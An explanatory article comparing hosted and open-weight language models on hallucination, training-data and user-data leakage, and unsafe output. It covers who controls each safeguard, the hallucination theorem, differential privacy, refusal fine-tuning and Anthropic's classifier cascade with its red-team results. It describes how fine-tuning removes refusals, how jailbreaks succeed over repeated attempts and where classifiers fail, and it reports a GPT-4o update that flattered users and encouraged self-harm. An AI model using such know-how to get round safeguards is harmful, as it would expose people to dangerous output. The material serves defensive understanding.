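# Controlling hallucination, data leakage and unsafe outputs in hosted and downloadable AI models

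## Hosted and downloadable models, and who can control each

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets by training the program on large amounts of text. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. Some developers keep the weights of their models on their own servers and let customers send requests through an API, an interface that programs use to communicate over a network. These models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are called closed-weight. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

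The term "open-weight" implies less openness than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open source has traditionally meant public code, data and methods, while many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. The weights matter most for control over a model's behaviour, because a user who has them can retrain the model for another purpose, and licence terms forbidding this are hard to enforce.

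Up to three parties stand between a model and the person using it. The developer trains the model, the provider runs it on servers for others, and the deployer builds it into a product or a workplace. OpenAI is both developer and provider of the models in ChatGPT, and a bank that builds a help desk on OpenAI's API is a deployer. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home takes on the roles of provider and deployer.

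All of these parties have to deal with hallucination and unsafe output. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court ruling. A model that declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge is abstaining. Unsafe output ranges from weapon instructions to encouragement of self-harm.

The third failure, data leakage, covers two problems with different causes. Training-data leakage is output that reproduces text or personal details memorised in training. The memorised material is in the weights, so every copy of the model contains it. User-data leakage is the exposure of users' prompts, files or conversations, and it usually starts in the logs and software around the model. Publishing a model's weights gives whatever it memorised to anyone who downloads them, and filters on the developer's server cannot stop those copies from revealing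 it. But publishing the weights also lets users keep their own data on their own machines, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, counts among the benefits of open weights.

### One request, two routes

Suppose a clinic employee pastes a patient's letter into a chat window and asks whether two of the drugs in it are dangerous together. The employee could be using GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and runs on its own servers. Or the employee could be running gpt-oss-20b on a laptop. It is the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025, and 16 gigabytes of memory are enough to run it, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The models were released about a year apart and differ greatly in ability, but OpenAI trained both, so they make a fair comparison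 of who can control what.

| Control | Hosted API | Copy on a laptop | Does it travel with the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer filters it | Same filtering, already done | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Developer; customers only through the provider's service | Developer first, then the user at will | Yes, but the user can undo it |
| System prompt | Provider and deployer write it | User writes it | No, only the training to follow it |
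| Input screening | Provider runs it | User may install it | No |
| Output screening | Provider runs it | User may install it | No |
| Output restrictions | Provider sets them | User sees everything | No |
| Account monitoring | Provider | Nobody | No |
| Patching | Provider updates the model for everyone | User chooses whether to update | No |
| Withdrawal | Provider switches the model off | Existing copies keep running | No |

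Two of these controls apply before the employee types anything. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data, mainly for hazardous biological knowledge, reusing filters from an earlier hosted model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes data processing that also reduces personal information. The model never trains on a document that a filter removes, so no copy of the model can recite it.

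The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. OpenAI used it to teach its downloadable gpt-oss models to refuse harmful requests. In the company's tests with known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse), the models held up about as well as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of the time. Anyone who downloads the models gets this refusal training too, but it is stored as numbers in a file, so they can override it with further training. To fine-tune a hosted model, a customer has to send the training examples to the provider, who can review them first.

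The system message, or system prompt, is a block of standing instructions that precedes the user's message. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to give the system message priority over a message from an application's developer, and the developer's message priority over the user's. In a hosted service, the provider can write the system message, the application's developer the second and the user the third. Someone who runs the model on their own laptop can write all three. The ranking still matters when a company serves gpt-oss to the public, but gpt-oss follows it less reliably than OpenAI's hosted o4-mini. In one test, where a user's message tried to make the model break a system instruction, gpt-oss-20b kept to the instruction 64% of the time and o4-mini 92%. OpenAI concluded that developers may be less able to stop a jailbreak of gpt-oss with a system message than OpenAI is with its hosted model.

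Once the request reaches OpenAI's servers, safety classifiers (separate models that score text as harmful or harmless) can check both the request and the answer. OpenAI tests Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with these switched off, to measure the model alone, and reports that the production safeguards make harmful answers much harder to obtain. The laptop has no such classifiers unless somebody adds them. Developers can publish filters with the weights, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but a user who runs the model can disable them. OpenAI tells businesses that in some settings they will need to add safeguards to gpt-oss to match those in its hosted products. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to use a web browsing tool, which tends to reduce hallucination, but the clinic has to connect that tool and keep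 it working.

Screening sometimes blocks legitimate requests, and customers of hosted models cannot avoid these false refusals. After OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models. The models' guardrails wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

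Output restrictions are cruder than classifiers. A provider can cap the length of an answer, stop it midway, or withhold the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word. The laptop's owner can see the full answer and these probabilities, along with the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before the final answer. OpenAI deliberately left this text untrained in gpt-oss so that researchers could monitor it. As a result, it can contain hallucinated material and language outside OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered. In the clinic, whoever set up the laptop is responsible for following that advice.

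A provider can also take into account who is asking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra applies stricter refusal rules to users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk, and the company monitors all requests in which the model uses tools. Before the launch, OpenAI said that it would at first limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. Similar monitoring has caught malicious users. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, and argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. The clinic has reason to see the provider's lack of access as an advantage, since a letter that never leaves the laptop cannot leak from a provider's logs.

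The last two controls matter when someone discovers a fault after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of the laptop model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled. A developer can publish a corrected open-weight model, but only users who install it benefit. Some organisations want to hold a model themselves precisely because the provider cannot then alter it or shut it down.

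### Between the server and the laptop

Most of the strongest open-weight models are too large for a laptop or any hardware a small organisation owns. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings* in September 2026. In practice, people use such models through a cloud company's API, and they do so in large numbers. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten busiest in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to hundreds of models.

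A cloud company that serves an open-weight model can use every server-side control in the table, including screening prompts, closing accounts and replacing a faulty version. The company makes a business decision about whether to use them, and a customer who dislikes that decision can take the same weights to another host. The model's developer may not be involved at all. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from hosted-only to downloadable within two weeks. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on October 23 that the model was available only through Moonshot's API, with the weights promised by November 4. Until the weights came out, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model completely.

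When a firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines or in a rented cloud account, its IT department becomes the provider. Employees use the model much like a hosted service, possibly with logs, filters and a fixed system prompt. Nobody outside supervises the firm, and its protection depends on what its own staff build. Customer data can stay inside the firm, which is often why firms choose this arrangement, but the firm has to secure the server itself.

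Models built into phones are the hardest to classify as hosted or downloadable. The weights sit on the user's device, but the manufacturer may not have published them, and it controls the software that apps use to reach the model. It can add a filter to that software and send out a new version of the model with a system update. However, it cannot see requests that the phone handles without contacting a server, and a phone that never updates keeps the old model. Memory also limits these models to small sizes. Smaller models hold less knowledge of the world and, as OpenAI observes of its own, tend to hallucinate more.

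### How the split arose

In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, for phishing or disinformation. It released progressively larger versions over several months and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. It did not publish the weights of GPT-3, which was much more capable. OpenAI (2020), which announced the company's first API in June of that year, gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse, since nobody could adjust access to an open model that turned out to be harmful. The early controls were heavy-handed by later standards. OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live and cut off uses such as spam and harassment. It also recommended that developers use measures such as content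 filters, length limits and active monitoring.

Other companies published their models' weights, most prominently Meta with its Llama family, but for some years these models were clearly weaker than hosted ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into one score, on which Llama 2 reached 39.9 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 75.7. Open models did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo on this score until July 2024, with the largest Llama 3.1 model. Five months later, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o.

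Since then Chinese developers have led in downloadable models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Among developers who build new models from existing ones, Llama's share fell from about 40% in late 2023 to around 10% in March 2026, according to the newsletter Technically, while Alibaba's Qwen became the usual starting point.

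### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between open-weight and closed models indicates how soon an ability that providers now guard with server-side controls will be available without them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days, by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since then. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the gap larger than measured.

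In cybersecurity, the lag between open-weight and closed models seems longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Lee and Barry found that the best open-weight model was about as capable as closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), summarizing the finding in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then, the leading closed models scored 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber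 performance from just four months ago*.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. One plausible explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to public benchmarks. If so, the shorter estimates somewhat understate how far open-weight models lag.

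The gap is wider than any of these figures for models that can run on the clinic's laptop, because the figures describe models that need a data centre. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier AI within a year.

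## What theory says about where safeguards can work

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own laptop could install most of the controls that the provider keeps on its servers. Whether they do depends largely on what they want from the model. A safeguard that the user can remove will protect people when the user wants it, but it won't stop a user who wants to misuse the model.

### Who wants the safeguard

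A model's operator, meaning whoever runs it, will keep a safeguard if they think the harm it prevents outweighs the expense, delay and false refusals it causes. For example, a lawyer who drafts a court filing with a downloaded model could lose the case and be penalized by the judge if the filing cites an invented ruling. The lawyer therefore has a strong reason to connect the model to a legal database and check every citation. A provider could do some of this work, but the lawyer does not need to be forced to do it.

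The clinic has a similar reason to guard its records, since a leak could bring lawsuits and drive patients away. But its interests are less aligned with its patients' than the lawyer's are with the client's, because patients bear much of the harm from a leak while the clinic pays for the security. A clinic that thinks nobody could trace a leak back to it will probably spend less on security than its patients would like.

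Someone seeking instructions for a weapon from a hosted model has to get past a filter that the provider keeps running. If they can run the model on their own machine, they can leave the filter out and train the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, and is mainly concerned about highly motivated malicious actors. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect mostly well-resourced actors to misuse the largest models in this way, because those models need so much computing power and expertise. But one capable person can strip a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

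The argument assumes that operators know which safeguards they have and can act on their wishes, which is often untrue of careless operators. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a downloaded model on its old customer emails to match the shop's tone. Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets eroded a model's safety training. The shop would prefer a safe model, but it may never notice that the refusals have weakened. A provider's filters would have kept running whether or not the shop had thought about them. This is a good reason to publish filters alongside the weights, since an operator who never changes the default settings won't remove the filters. Casper and colleagues consider publishing them potentially very valuable.

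People at risk of harming themselves are a harder case, because what they want can change. Someone who runs their own model might set up a filter on suicide methods, want it for months, and then turn it off in a crisis. That person is both the operator and the one who needs protection, so we can't apply the incentive argument until we decide which of their wishes counts. With a hosted model, someone else controls the filter, but even a filter the user can remove may help if removing it takes longer than the impulse lasts.

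Central control helps only if the company that holds it behaves well. The GPT-4o update that encouraged self-harm came from the provider itself, and a cloud company that loses customers over false refusals has a reason to loosen its filters. The incentive argument therefore applies to providers too, and central control stops someone seeking weapons only if the provider is willing to use it.

### Faults found after release

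A second argument concerns faults discovered after release. A provider can patch or withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can recall released weights, which is why *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls their release irreversible. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never undo that decision.

This asymmetry gives developers a reason to wait. Holding back the weights for a year is worth roughly the chance that someone finds a serious fault in that year, multiplied by the harm that a patch or withdrawal would then prevent. Developers have to weigh this against the benefits that users and researchers lose during the year. The argument therefore supports more caution before release, but it doesn't show that developers should never release weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that warning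 signs in pre-release tests trigger action at a lower level for open-weight models than for closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important.

The argument depends on someone finding the fault, the provider acting on it, and nobody stealing the weights in the meantime. It also depends on withdrawal taking a dangerous ability out of circulation, which won't happen if equally capable models can already be downloaded. So many experts judge a release by its marginal risk, which is how much it raises or lowers risk compared with what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus on this test.

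OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows how the test works. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on questions about the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biology. But the open-weight models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 performed comparably, so similar models would have remained available even if OpenAI had been able to withdraw gpt-oss. The test's weakness is that every developer can point to the others' models, so a series of releases can add a lot of risk together even if each adds little.

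Irreversibility also benefits users, because a clinic that has tested a downloaded model on its own letters knows it can still use the same model next year.

### Why models guess

A model can invent citations even when the lawyer using it wants true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains where false statements come from, and the explanation applies equally whether the model runs on a server or a laptop.

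They start with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Assume, generously, that the text contains no errors. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and set up a true-or-false test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If that probability is greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors, count the model's answer as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

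generation error rate ≥ 2 × (test error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements it rates above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up.

A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to false output. It may give an error a probability above the threshold, in which case it will produce that error with at least twice the error's weight in the test. Or it may give a valid statement a probability below the threshold. If the model is well calibrated, the statements below the threshold have about the same total probability in its output as in real text. The valid ones are few and each has a low probability, so they account for only part of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

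Birthdays are the clearest example of facts that a model can't infer from patterns, because nothing about a person's name helps to predict the date, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. For facts like these, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" adapts Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. It shows that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of the facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections, which for birthdays and a billion training examples come to about one percentage point plus the calibration gap.

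Models rarely get country capitals wrong because the training text repeats them so often. It also repeats the titles of published works, yet models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper in *Nature*, suggests that the model may be poorly suited to the task, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the lawyer should look up citations instead of relying on the model's memory, which is possible with either a hosted or a downloaded model.

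Real training text contains errors, which should make hallucination worse than the theorem's bound implies. The bound depends on good calibration, which is typical after pretraining but not after the later training that turns a model into a product. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated before that later training and less so afterwards. So the theorem doesn't prove that finished products must hallucinate. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can abstain, although none will reach 100% accuracy because some questions are unanswerable.

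The proofs also differ in what they count as false. The birthday result extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, which defines a fact as anything that belongs to the body of documents the training text comes from. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement were true. The 2025 proof is more flexible because it allows errors to be defined as actual falsehoods.

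Models that can abstain often guess instead, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers and researchers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so even an unsure model scores better on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, which favours the versions that guess.

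The authors propose stating a penalty in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is greater than zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. Here is what the rule means for a model that is 80% sure of an answer:

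| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper gives the cost at t = 0.75 as 2, a misprint that the *Nature* version corrects.

For that version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading hosted models. The model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, this lowered GPT-5's share of right answers from 49% to 42%, but the published scores imply that it also cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question included the scoring rule, the remedy raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero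 when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

The lawyer could use this remedy on a laptop or through an API, with some extra computing. Neither choice changes how benchmarks reward the models' developers. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, because a model graded only on accuracy should still guess when its search finds nothing. The proposed cure assumes that developers optimise for benchmark scores, and that models which learn to obey a stated threshold will also be careful when nobody states one. The second assumption is uncertain, and the authors acknowledge that people rarely specify a threshold in real prompts.

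### Privacy built into the weights

The lawyer and the clinic can protect their own interests when they run a model, but a patient whose letter is in the training data can't, because other people run the model and one of them may be trying to extract the letter. Downloaded weights don't include the provider's output filters, so any protection meant to last after release has to be in the weights themselves.

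Differential privacy can provide this. It limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D a set of training records, and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For a language model, the result is the complete set of weights. The inequality means that training would have been almost as likely to produce these weights without the patient's letter, so even someone who studies every weight can learn little about whether the letter was in the training data.

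Epsilon (ε) sets how much difference "almost" allows, and smaller values give stronger protection. Leaving δ aside, an epsilon of 0.1 means that the letter can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. The factor rises to about 7.4 at an epsilon of 2 and nearly 3,000 at 8. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. It needs to be far smaller than 1 divided by the number of records, because otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full could meet the definition.

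An old survey technique uses randomness to protect privacy. Researchers ask people whether they have broken a certain law, and tell each person to flip a coin before answering. If the coin lands tails, the person answers truthfully. If it lands heads, the person flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who broke the law says "yes" with probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 for someone who didn't. The ratio is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and delta is zero. No single "yes" proves that someone broke the law, but the researchers can still estimate how many people did. Developers get a similar effect in training by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise.

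The guarantee still holds after the weights are released because of a property called post-processing. Let f be anything that someone might later do with the weights, such as prompting the model, fine-tuning it or inspecting its numbers. For any set S of outcomes of f, let T be the set of weights that lead to them. Then f(M(D)) falls in S exactly when M(D) falls in T. The original inequality applies to T, so the guarantee holds for f with the same ε and δ. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a review classifier trained with differential privacy and then fine-tuned without it on different data. The guarantee for the original reviews still holds.

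An output filter is one choice of f, which the provider applies to a model that may have memorised anything. It can make the filtered answers safe, but it does not change the model's weights, and anyone who has those weights can apply a different f.

The proof assumes that nobody uses the private records again in the later steps. The guarantee covers only the data that the developer trained on with differential privacy. Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning leaves the much larger pretraining data unprotected, which *VaultGemma* (2025) describes as a source of false security. The guarantee also doesn't cover the letters that the clinic's staff paste into a prompt, which are user data.

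The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient appears in ten letters and each letter is a separate record, with delta at zero the epsilon for the patient is up to ten times the epsilon for a letter. An epsilon of 2 can become 20, which allows the patient's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of nearly 500 million and so guarantees practically nothing. Private information in ordinary language often spreads across records in this way. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives examples such as a company credit card that more than a hundred employees share, and one person passing on another's secret.

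Differential privacy can also make hallucination worse. A fact that appears only once in the training data is already hard to learn, and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way produce false statements in place of the facts they failed to learn.

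Differential privacy does not help against the weapons seeker, because it hides only what a few records contain, and a model can still learn dangerous knowledge that appears in many documents. A developer can remove those documents before training, and anyone who downloads the weights then gets a model that was not trained on them. But the post-processing proof does not extend to this safeguard, because a determined user may find the missing documents elsewhere and train the model on them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious enough.

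## Tests of fine-tuning and classifiers on providers' servers

Further training can remove a model's refusals because the model learned them in training that followed pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with the answers they want.

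### Teaching refusals by example

A training pair might consist of the request "Write a text that will scare my ex into dropping the court case" and the answer "I can't help with that." Call the request x and the words of the answer y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. (Models actually work with words and word fragments, known as tokens.) The training program calculates a loss for the pair:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

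Each p is the probability the model assigns to the next word of the desired answer, given the request and the words of the answer so far. The program changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this for many other pairs.

Suppose the model initially assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 to the five words of the refusal. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 7.1. The chance of exactly this answer is the product of the five probabilities, or 0.08%. If training raises them to 0.9, 0.95, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99, the loss falls to 0.23 and the chance rises to about 80%. With enough varied pairs, the model also learns to refuse similar requests it has never seen. The formula is the same whatever the answer says, so training on compliant answers can undo the refusals.

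OpenAI used this method in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. First, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by people, mostly from a team of about 40 contractors. Then the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers they would prefer. Finally, InstructGPT answered another 31,000 prompts while an algorithm adjusted its weights to earn higher scores from the reward model. For the largest version, the first and last stages together took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

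On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also better at following an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. But it sometimes hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

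The effect on harmful content depended on the instructions. When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the two were about equally toxic, and when a prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it to prioritize helpfulness to the user even when a request was potentially harmful, so it also got better at following harmful instructions. The version trained only with supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic, but the contractors liked its answers least, possibly because many were very short or broken.

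Developers have since added training aimed at harmful requests. OpenAI now uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach its models to reason before they answer, and says this helps them follow its safety policies. It also trains them against other models that try to jailbreak them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Part of this difference may come from the choice of prompts, since the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card use prompts designed to jailbreak earlier models. Half the prompts in those fixed tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

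A refusal rate of 91.5% gives less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of failing, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why providers don't rely on trained refusals alone.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Anthropic calls its main safety classifiers Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training examples from a constitution, or set of written rules. These rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, published in 2025, added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of live traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a successor in three steps.

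The first step was to judge each answer in the context of the request. The 2025 design used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, but the second did not receive the request. This was a weakness because the same words can be harmless in reply to one question and dangerous in reply to another. "Forty minutes at 200 degrees" could be advice about bread or about a chemical reaction. The new exchange classifier scores the request, then keeps scoring the answer together with the request as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model now had to process the answers.

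The second step reduced that overhead with a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Since the small classifier can't refuse anything, its false alarms use computing time but don't block users. Anthropic could therefore give it a low threshold for flagging exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one, that it passes on about 10% of traffic, and that it accounts for about 77% of the total cost. These figures are consistent. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

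1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units

The small classifier, which runs first, accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or 77%, of the total. Passing on fewer exchanges could therefore save at most the remaining 23%, so any large saving had to come from the first stage.

The third step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model has already calculated. As a language model processes each token, every one of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

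z = w · ψ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, w is the list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The score z can be any number, and the second line turns it into a probability p that the exchange is harmful. This takes little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for Gemma 3, an open-weight family from Google, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model (parameters are roughly weights) needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

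A probe that scored every token separately would raise many false alarms, since one odd word can produce a high score. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens in a row score −4 and the next scores 8, the last token alone gives a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of all 16 is −3.25, which gives less than 4%. A run of high scores would still raise the average. In use, Anthropic replaces this with a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, so the system has to store only one number.

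Training the probe is also difficult because each label applies to an entire exchange. A conversation might begin with ordinary chemistry homework and end with instructions for a weapon. If training treated every token in it as harmful, the probe would learn to flag homework. Anthropic instead weights each position in the exchange in proportion to e^z̄, so the loss depends mostly on the positions with the highest scores. If one passage scores −4 and another scores 3, the second gets 99.9% of the weight, and the probe can rate the homework as harmless with almost no penalty. The same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation, which matters because one alarm can stop the whole answer.

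On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the best probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks. It did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the large one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than either alone, partly because they made different mistakes. In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier. For those exchanges the system uses a weighted average of the two scores:

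final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe scores an exchange at 2 and the classifier scores it at −3, the final score is −0.25, so the classifier can largely override a probe score that marks the exchange as suspicious.

Training a probe like this requires access to the model's activations. Any company that serves a model from its own copy of the weights has that access, including a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model, but a business that uses a closed model through an API does not.

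### How well the safeguards held up

Anthropic tested each version by paying outsiders to break it (red-teaming), with the largest rewards ranging from $25,000 to $35,000. Participants had to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details drawn from an unprotected model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

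| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

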